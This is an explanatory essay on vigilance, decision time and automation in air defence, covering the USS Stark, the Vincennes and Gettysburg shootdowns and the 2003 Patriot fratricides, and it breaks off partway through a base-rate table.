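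Supervision worked best. During a two-and-a-quarter-hour watch, a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant visited each trainee about four times, stayed until a signal came and pointed it out if the trainee missed it. By the last period the supervised group was 46 per cent ahead of the others. Which man visited made no significant difference. In another experiment a panel lit up green or red to show trainees whether they had caught each signal, but this feedback produced no significant gain. So the supervised trainees probably did better because someone was watching them.

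Trainees who earned 20 cents for each detection and lost 20 cents for each miss did better than the others at first, but not later in the session. When the payments stopped, they did worse than people who had never received any.

Bergum found that performance declined much less when signals were easy to notice. Trainees who watched for a meter needle to swing detected 95 per cent of signals, against 82 per cent with the lamps. Designers can therefore avoid part of the problem by making important signals loud, bright or long.

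Busy operators may not show the usual decline in performance over time. *Increasing Personnel Effectiveness in Electronic Systems* (Ringel, 1962) describes a test of 18 trackers at Missile Master, an Army air-defence control centre at Fort Meade, Maryland. They followed between 3 and 18 real aircraft on their own consoles for an hour. Accuracy fell as the number of aircraft rose. It slipped slightly within each ten-minute period but did not change significantly from one period to the next. Trackers with more aircraft followed a smaller share of them perfectly but a larger number, so Ringel recommended that commanders consider giving each tracker ten or more. Supervisors' ratings did not predict which trackers would do well.

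Researchers still argue about why attention declines. Some think a dull task gives people too little to do, so their minds wander (the underload account). Others think constant watching is hard work that uses up attention faster than people can recover it (the depletion account). Joel Warm and colleagues defended the depletion account in their 2008 paper *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*.

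Neither underload nor depletion fully explains the Fort Bliss results. If underload were the whole problem, giving the trainees extra signals to respond to should have helped, but it tended to make them worse at detecting the real ones. Trainees who knew when the watch would end detected 18 per cent more signals in the last period than in the one before, which is hard to explain if they were depleted. They had done worse than the others in the middle of the watch, so they may have been saving their effort. Bergum preferred to explain the decline by motivation. Rest breaks helped, but this does not show which explanation is right, because a break relieves both boredom and fatigue.

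The Stark's watch officers had been on duty for more than an hour, long enough for the vigilance decrement to appear. That alone cannot explain what happened, because the radar operator followed the aircraft continuously and Moncrief knew it was there. They had trouble judging what its presence meant after months in which similar flights had passed without harm, and a first attack is rarer than any signal in a laboratory vigilance task.

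The radar-warning receiver is a better example of a vigilance problem. It had an alarm, the kind of obvious signal that people rarely miss, but the operator had turned it off because it was triggered too easily and distracted him from his other work. He therefore had to spot any missile warning by eye, on a screen he was also using for something else. He saw none, though the receiver may have failed to identify the missiles. If he did miss a warning, this was partly because the receiver had given too many false alarms.

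### How many seconds a ship has

A simple calculation shows when human speed does become the limit. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe the Stark's equipment. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it crosses the radar horizon. The distance to that horizon in kilometres is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from 27.6 kilometres away. Suppose that the crew wants to destroy it 5 kilometres from the ship, which leaves 22.6 kilometres in which to act.

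| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to 5 km | 75 s | 25 s |
| Detecting and tracking the missile | 8 s | 8 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 6 s | 6 s |
| Time left for a decision | 61 s | 11 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time for a decision to less than a fifth, because detection and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. A crew that still had to arm its chaff launchers, which took 45 seconds on the Stark, would finish with 16 seconds to spare against the slower missile but would not finish in time against the faster one.

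Faster reactions would hardly change this. Cutting the time for a choice from 0.68 seconds to 0.32 saves about a third of a second, while raising the radar from 20 to 40 metres extends its horizon to about 35 kilometres and adds more than 8 seconds of warning against the faster missile. Detecting the aircraft before it fires helps most, because a radar can detect a high-flying aircraft long before a missile near the water. The Stark's crew had the aircraft on its screen at 70 miles, so the time it could use to respond came before the launch.

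Suppose several missiles arrive together and the operator needs 10 seconds to check and approve each shot. The operator can approve six shots in time against the slower missiles, the last with a second to spare, but only one against the faster missiles. The second approval would come after 20 seconds, which is 9 seconds too late, so adding more interceptors would not help. An operator who needs 12 seconds per shot could not approve any in time against the faster missiles.

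The spacing of the missiles matters as much as their number. If the faster missiles cross the horizon 20 seconds apart, roughly the interval between the two that hit the Stark, the operator can finish with each before the next appears. An attacker therefore gains most by making the missiles arrive at once. The defender can respond by letting the operator approve firing at a whole group with one decision, provided the ship has enough interceptors and can guide them all at the same time. But the operator then has less chance to notice that one of the tracks is a friendly aircraft.

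### Deciding before the missile appears

Automatic modes deal with the shortage of time by having people decide earlier. The Phalanx gun is the extreme case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, it was designed to fire 3,000 rounds a minute at any missile that came within about a mile. A missile at 300 metres a second covers that mile in little more than 5 seconds, and one at 900 metres a second in less than 2. Nobody can usefully approve a shot in that time. With the gun on automatic, the crew has decided, perhaps minutes earlier, that anything approaching in a certain way is a target.

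Larger systems allow finer control. On ships with the Aegis combat system, the crew can specify in advance, while it has time to think, which kinds of track the system may engage by itself. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes a mode called Auto-Special, in which the crew is on the loop for such tracks, meaning that it can intervene but need not approve each engagement. U.S. policy on autonomous weapons makes an exception for defences of this kind, where an attack leaves too little time for people to approve each engagement.

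If the crew decides earlier, it has less information. Brindel said that he normally kept the Phalanx off automatic because it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. Friendly and neutral aircraft were about every day, so this fear was reasonable for most of the patrol. It was a weaker reason by 9.05, when an aircraft had locked its radar on to the ship and turned towards it. According to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis, Moncrief should then have switched the gun to automatic, locked the fire-control radar on to the aircraft and turned the ship. The radar lock might have warned the pilot off even if he had missed the radio call.

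Those steps required someone to notice and understand the turn within a minute or so, and a working gun with its operator at his post, but they did not require fast reactions. The Navy could have corrected the Stark's mistake by telling crews to trust their automatic systems more and to act sooner on a suspicious track, but acting sooner also carries a risk. Fourteen months later the crew of another American warship in the Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes, mistook an airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down.

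## Two Aegis cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

The crew of the Stark never fired a weapon, while the crews of two other American ships, both cruisers, fired in good time but at the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus crossing the Strait of Hormuz to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. The Vincennes's crew got the airliner's movements wrong even though the ship's computer had them right, whereas the Gettysburg's screens were already showing the crew a wrong picture.

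Both ships carried Aegis, the U.S. Navy's radar and weapon-control system. Its radar tracks many aircraft at once, its computers combine the radar data with information from other sensors and ships, and the crew watches the resulting tracks on consoles and large screens. Aegis also guides the ship's missiles. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People still had to do that. By 2024 the Gettysburg had the latest version of the system, according to American Homefront Project (2025).

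### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes inquiry, could check the crew's memories against the ship's tapes, which recorded the airliner's position, altitude and speed second by second.

The crew of the Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The boats had been challenging merchant ships, and at 6.15 GMT the cruiser's helicopter reported that some of them had fired at it. The cruiser closed in at high speed with the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, and both ships opened fire on the boats at 6.43. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and flew towards the ships. Airliners and military aircraft shared that airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

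| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6.50 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 6.51 | 29 miles away, at 7,000 feet | The ship told its commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
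| 6.52 | 20 miles away, at about 10,000 feet | The captain held his fire and had a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 6.53 | 16 miles away at 11,230 feet, then 14 miles away at 12,000 | An operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 6.54 | 10 miles away, at 12,950 feet and still climbing | The ship fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. In the same minute its pilot had made a routine position report to the controllers at Bandar Abbas.

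Fogarty calculated that the captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For most of that time he was directing the battle against the boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

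The crew made two main errors. It identified the aircraft as an F-14, and it then reported a dive that never happened.

The first error came from a transponder code. Civil and military aircraft both answer electronic challenges in Mode III, but military aircraft can also answer in Mode II. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, with the code 6760. The identification supervisor also saw a Mode II code, 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His device listened for replies from one small area at a time, and that area stayed over the airfield at Bandar Abbas until somebody moved it by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, and he seems to have assumed that the device was following it. At roughly 250 knots, the airliner would have flown about six miles in those 90 seconds.

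Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas had probably sent the code. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main system, which attached each reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator labelled the track "F-14" on a large screen. People who had never seen the code could now see the label, so an identification based on one momentary reading on one device appeared to be common knowledge in the room.

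The second error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator kept reporting that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed, although his own console should have shown it climbing. By the end he was reportedly shouting. He later said that he had spoken in every gap on the circuit because he feared that the officers, busy with the boats, would forget about the aircraft.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. This is plausible, because the crew had many reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a sea battle with American forces. Rogers also had the Stark in mind, and the Navy had since reminded captains that they did not have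 to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

The crew's recent experience may have misled it too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A sailor could easily conclude from this that an aircraft worth challenging is nearly always military. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area in one week. Ships rarely challenged airliners because most were easy to recognise, so the figures were little help in identifying an aircraft that was hard to recognise.

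The medical officers arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and they said only that scenario fulfilment "could seem" to apply. Fogarty suggested a simpler possibility, that the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Some of the evidence fits this well. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, described the reports as a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the descent a listener would infer from hearing ranges of "15, 14, 13" miles as thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

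Several other operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which confusing altitude with range does not explain. Fogarty concluded that one of them had remembered a real altitude from the wrong moment, 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling through 7,800 feet.

A third explanation is that operators looked up the airliner under an old track number. The Vincennes first reported it to other ships as track 4474, but within about a minute the number changed to 4131. The system then gave 4474 to a different aircraft, 110 miles away, so an operator who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's data. At least one operator called up 4474 at 6.52, when it showed an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up,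 but the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet and its track disappeared 40 seconds later, so it can't easily account for the reports of a dive in the last minute. Fogarty ruled out a different fault, in which two aircraft share one number on the data link at the same time. The tapes could not settle the question because they did not preserve what the captain and his two senior officers called up on their own consoles.

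All three explanations depend partly on the displays. Four large screens showed the officers each track's position, course and speed, but could not show its current altitude. Someone had to read the altitude on a smaller screen and remember the previous reading to know whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens also drew the airliner's corridor as a single line, although it was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers thought this unusual for an airliner.

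The crew took the aircraft's silence as another sign of hostility. The Vincennes broadcast warnings on the military and civil emergency channels. Fogarty thought that the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and with two sets of controllers, was probably not listening to the civil channel. Even a pilot who was listening might not have realised that a warning to an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14" was meant for him. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, broadcast a clearer warning that included the airliner's transponder code, but only in the last minute or so. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had turned at an American frigate's request and almost immediately had a near miss with another airliner.

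### Who doubted the F-14, and who was to blame

At least one officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft climbing slowly, jumped to his feet and told Rogers that it was a "possible COMAIR", the Navy's abbreviation for a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody seems to have followed up on the warning.

Two crew members on the Sides worked out that the aircraft was an airliner. They remembered reporting this to the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. One observer described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial flight. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere, only seconds before the launch according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. He had less to fear, because the aircraft was not flying at his ship. Still, crew on an older ship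 had correctly identified the same aircraft at the same time, and they had no effective way to pass that on.

The organisation of the Vincennes's crew made objections less useful. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and a less experienced man had taken over that officer's usual post. Crist thought this removed a check on the reports coming from the consoles. The officer beside Rogers also had to talk to other ships by radio. When the coordinator reported a dive, that officer passed it to Rogers as a fact without checking the altitude on his own console. He told the inquiry that he trusted the men he worked with and had no reason to doubt them.

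Fogarty recommended no punishment. He found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, and that Aegis had worked as designed. But he also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. In the weeks before publication, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, based on leaks, that the inquiry would fault the sailors rather than Aegis. The published report, however, cleared the sailors of misconduct and also recommended changes to Aegis, including showing altitude on the large screens and adding a listening area that follows the selected aircraft.

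Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought they probably made no difference. He reasoned that the track would have remained "unknown, assumed enemy" even if nobody had mentioned an F-14, and that an attacker could also climb, use a civil code and follow an air corridor. Crist thought the final report of a dive might have been "pivotal" and formally censured the officer who passed it on. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the officer as Commander Lustig. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, sided with Crowe and withdrew the censure.

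Crist has the stronger argument. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals he expected from an attacker, so he was weighing evidence and willing to wait. Fogarty himself considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. A correct report of a steady climb might not have saved the airliner, but it would have given Rogers a reason to wait longer.

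Critics outside the inquiry focused on the earlier decision to fight the boats. In 1989 David Carlson, who had commanded the Sides, argued in the Naval Institute's magazine that the Vincennes had been too aggressive and too eager for action. Newsweek reported in 1992 that the cruiser had been in Iranian waters during the battle, and Crowe acknowledged this. If these critics are right, the captain was partly responsible for his shortage of time, because he had chosen to fight gunboats near a busy airport and the battle took up attention he needed for the aircraft.

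### Displays for deciding under stress

Fogarty and Crist both called for research into stress on ships like the Vincennes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. The Navy also began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through the 1990s.

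Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues in the programme built an experimental display to deal with the kinds of mistake made on the Vincennes. It drew each aircraft's height and distance as a line over time, so an officer could see a climb without comparing numbers from memory. It also set out the evidence for and against each possible identity of an aircraft, so an officer who suspected an F-14 would see the facts that did not fit.

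The researchers tested the display with experienced officers in simulated engagements. Officers who used it identified more of the important contacts early, asked fewer questions to clarify the situation and took more defensive action against imminent threats. The last result is encouraging for a ship in the Stark's position, but it addresses the Vincennes case less directly, because that crew defended itself against a harmless aircraft. Other TADMUS researchers trained teams to volunteer information before a colleague had to ask for it, and these teams also did better in simulations.

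### The Gettysburg and the returning jets

The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the strike group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. In December 2024 the group was in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at ships for more than a year. The Navy released its 152-page investigation of the shootdown a year later, with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out.

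The cruiser's crew had worked too little with the rest of the group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut joint training at sea before the deployment from a planned ten days to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. It rejoined about three days before the shootdown, and its crew took no part in planning that evening's air strikes on Yemen. Members of its watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

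The strikes began at about 5 p.m., and Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down on the cruiser from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis hit back sooner than the crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, an official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that this surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to say he was worried about it.

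As the jets came back to land, the cruiser was changing its watch. One of its helicopters was also landing, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage. The group's airborne radar plane had a radar fault. The cruiser's "identification, friend or foe" equipment was failing too, as it had on and off for weeks. It sometimes showed old replies, and sometimes did not show replies in the current military mode or match them to the right track. The new watch did not know about the failure, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

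The watch believed every friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s on their way to the carrier appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

The first jet was serving as a tanker that night, about ten miles from the carrier, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* (2024), which cites a source who spoke to Fox News. Its two crew members watched the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile coming. The pilot accelerated, saw the missile's motor burn out and decided to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third F/A-18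 but did not fire at it.

The strike group's lawyer was apparently the first person on its staff to notice a possible mistake. At 11.25 p.m. GMT the lawyer saw blue, friendly symbols on a track that the staff had been treating as a missile. Then somebody called over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread, but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the staff's watch gave no order to cease fire.

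### What the Navy concluded

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, cohesion in the strike group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake and insisting until someone listens. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

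The official summary does not mention the equipment, and The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed. That claim is hard to accept, because The Aviationist's own account lists the malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown, and the investigators counted the faulty identification and data-link equipment among the circumstances of the decision. A senior officer told TWZ that the Navy had traced part of the identification problem to Aegis software and found it "across the board" in the fleet. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting such faults and started 15 training initiatives.

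Since the problem was widespread, it can't be the whole explanation either. More than 30 American warships fought in the same campaign, but only the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. Some combination of three factors set it apart. Its crew did not know the equipment was failing, did not know the plan and had just taken over the watch.

The public versions of the investigation include little of the captain's own defence beyond his worry about the jets' new job. One strike group official told investigators that the joint training had been too rushed for anyone to learn from what went wrong. The aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be held responsible or to be preventing a repeat, and some of their accounts reached social media. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, took some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. Hodges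 gave up his command on 30 January 2025. The Navy said then that the change was on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025), so it is unclear whether this was a punishment.

### Silence as evidence

Both crews treated an aircraft that did not answer as more likely to be an enemy. This is reasonable only if a friendly or neutral aircraft would have received the question and its answer would have reached the ship.

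In a made-up example, a crew thinks an unknown contact is four times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. With working equipment, one friendly jet in 20 fails to answer an electronic challenge, and missiles never answer. If the contact stays silent, the odds change from 4 to 1 in favour of a jet to 5 to 1 in favour of a missile. But if the equipment is broken and shows no replies, silence is not evidence either way, and the odds should stay at 4 to 1 in favour of a jet. A crew that does not know about the fault could reason correctly from what it sees, conclude that the contact is probably a missile, and fire at a friendly jet.

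This makes the missing fault report at the Gettysburg's change of watch especially serious. The Vincennes's crew had a similar problem with its radio warnings, because it could not tell whether the pilot could hear them.

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | About seven minutes from detection to launch; under four for the captain | Enough to prevent the mistake, according to the investigators |
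| What the machine knew | The correct height, course and civil code | Positions of two jets, wrongly tagged as unknown |
| What the crew believed | An F-14 was diving to attack | Cruise missiles were approaching |
| Who doubted it | One officer on board; crew members on the Sides | The strike group's lawyer; the pilots under fire |
| What came of the doubt | The captain raised his hand | Nearly five minutes passed without an order to cease fire |

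### Would more time or more automation have helped?

Rogers had said that he would fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was 10 miles away, which gave him about another minute and a half at 380 knots. Meanwhile, the reports became more alarming and less accurate. More time helps only if somebody uses it to check what the crew believes against a separate source, which on the Vincennes would have meant glancing at a number on a console. The staff of the Truman's strike group had almost five minutes after the first report, and at least one person had a correct blue symbol in front of them, but the staff still gave no order. Both crews would probably have benefited more from one person with the authority and habit of saying "stop" than from extra minutes.

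Geography also limited the time the Vincennes crew had. The airliner took off 47 miles away, so no radar could have detected it in flight any farther out. A captain there can gain time mainly by staying away from the airport or avoiding a gunfight.

Automation would have affected the two ships differently. Aegis on the Vincennes had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civil code, so a rule that allowed it to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner. But if the rule had been to fire at any unidentified aircraft that left an Iranian military airfield, ignored warnings and came within 10 miles, Aegis would have destroyed the airliner even with perfect data. The result depends on what the rule's writers think an attack looks like, and in July 1988 they would probably have thought much as the crew did. More limited automation looks safer, such as an alarm that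 sounds when someone reports a dive but the radar shows a climb.

Automatic firing on the Gettysburg would have made things worse if it had relied on the same faulty tags. The crew did not fire at the third jet, but a computer programmed to shoot down unknown contacts on that course might have fired at all three. Better automation could have helped earlier in the evening by detecting the failing identification equipment and alerting the new watch. Without such a warning, the operator needs some other reason to distrust the screen. Patriot crews faced the same difficulty in 2003, when their computer classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

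## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first weeks of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three people on board. Mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces are called fratricide. In the same weeks, Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. The same equipment and training produced both results, so the shootdowns are harder to correct than a simple malfunction, because a crew that hesitated longer might have spared an aircraft but let a missile through.

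### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot while the Army was still developing it, and he asked an engineer at the main contractor where the rules for its automatic mode came from. The engineer said Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s and gave up under a treaty with the Soviet Union. This account depends on Hawley's memory, decades later, of what one engineer told him, but it would explain why automatic mode was such a departure. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot gave its crew slightly more help than Hawk, the missile system before it, while in automatic mode the computer ran most of the battle.

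Once a Safeguard crew had permission to fire, the computer did nearly everything else. This suited the job because friendly aircraft do not fly at the edge of space, and almost anything falling from there during a nuclear attack would be part of the attack. A warhead that got through would also do far more harm than a wasted interceptor. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets, drones and missiles, where a fast aircraft returning to base can resemble an attacker.

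A simple rule shows how much this matters. A defender who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should fire when

p > F / (F + M)

Here p is the chance that the target is hostile, F is the harm done by shooting a friend, and M is the harm done by letting an enemy through. If missing a warhead is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken shot, the defender should fire at anything with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the formula does not describe Patriot's software. The same evidence can therefore justify firing at a target at the edge of space but not at one a few miles above an air base.

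When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. Hawley says the mode was included because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies. The studies he worked on had already found it too brittle for use against aircraft. But in 1988 the Army began upgrading Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a crew to approve each step, and automatic mode became useful.

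### Confidence after the 1991 war

Patriot crews first used automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Scud missiles Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army at first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, but within about a year it lowered its estimate to 79 per cent over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel. Slate also reports estimates of 9 per cent from the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, and 2 per cent from the Israeli military. The debate continued until at least 1999, when *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed two Army studies and a rival analysis by two MIT scientists.

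Hawley heard anecdotes about near misses with friendly aircraft during the war, but no crew shot down a friendly aircraft. In his view the Army congratulated itself, became complacent and came to rely on automatic mode. It also shortened crews' training and staffed them with less experienced people. Even if the Army's figures for Scud hits were right, they were weak grounds for this confidence, because hitting Scuds shows little about whether the computer can tell a friendly jet from a missile.

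In 1992, while working on a project for the air-defence school at Fort Bliss, Hawley wrote a paper that applied existing research on automation to air defence. He also urged the people who developed Patriot's equipment and training to be careful with automatic mode, but he says he had no success. Twelve years later, a senior warrant officer who had investigated the shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

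This is Hawley's own recollection, and he did not publish the 1992 version, so outsiders cannot check how specific the warning was. More generally, he thinks specialists can foresee the kinds of error people will make with an automated system but are bad at predicting when the errors will occur or how many there will be.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 11.48 p.m. GMT on 22 March 2003 (2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March), according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. An American Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and destroyed it.

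Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war were there to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no orders to shoot at aircraft, so a crew following its orders could hit one only by mistaking it for a missile. That mistake also removed a safeguard, because the rules of self-defence allowed the crew to fire at a missile that seemed to be heading for its own radar.

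In a written statement to Parliament, Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, said that no single cause was to blame. One factor was the Tornado's "identification, friend or foe" equipment, which had failed. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) quotes another factor from the statement, "wide classification criteria". Wide criteria help a computer to recognise a missile that behaves unexpectedly, but they also make it more likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile.

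Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in *Machine Failing*, the British inquiry put it at about a minute. The two figures may be counted from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the computer labelled it. The crew could have sent another electronic challenge and called its headquarters in a minute, but could hardly have done either in 10 seconds. The inquiry's wording suggests that the crew made the final decision to fire, so a person in the loop probably did not catch the mistake.

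### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the battery belonged to the enemy and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

By then commanders no longer wanted the system to fire without a further check. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could stay in automatic mode and work through an engagement but could not launch. Whether a missile launched now depended on both launcher status and control mode.

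| | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | A launch only if the operator fires |
| Automatic mode | No launch | A launch unless the operator stops it |

About a week after the F-16 incident, a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screens. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding explains that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles.

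The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant the crews to prepare to fire, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Their computers already had a target, and only the standby setting was preventing a launch. When the crews took the launchers off standby, the first available one fired.

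The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by flying into it. Near the end of its flight, it searches with its own seeker. The seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found the nearby F/A-18. The pilot was Lieutenant Nathan White, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough information to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and relied on hindsight. The board's case depends on how clear that information was at the time, and its full report is classified. The mistake before the launch is easier to understand. Commanders had put the crews back in the loop by using a switch meant for preparing the launchers, so using that switch could now launch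 a missile. In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have prepared the launchers without firing, as he intended.

### Two engagements in eleven

Army researchers often cite a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. Of the 11 engagements by American units that they count, nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. Hawley once described all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, but the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Ding reaches 25 per cent, or 3 of 12, by adding the F-16 incident. That incident was a mistake between friendly forces, but it does not belong in a rate of wrongful Patriot engagements because the Patriot did not fire.

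With so few engagements, one shootdown fewer would have cut the rate from about one in five to one in ten. The rate depends even more on what the shootdowns are compared with. Patriots fired at two aircraft and both were friendly, a failure rate of 100 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and fewer than one in 20,000 ended in a Patriot shootdown. An air force would find even that unacceptable, but it is a different kind of problem from a weapon that is wrong one time in five. The computer and its crews handled almost every friendly aircraft correctly, but there were so many that a very rare error still killed people.

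The record also does not show that American crews were worse than allied ones. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American fire units and 22 from four other countries. If every unit had been equally likely to make each of the two mistakes, there would have been about a 42% chance that American units made both.

### Why most alarms can be false

This is the base-rate problem. When real threats are rare, even an accurate classifier produces more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile and that the classifier identifies both hostile and friendly tracks correctly 99 per cent of the time.

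| | Hostile | Friendly | Total |
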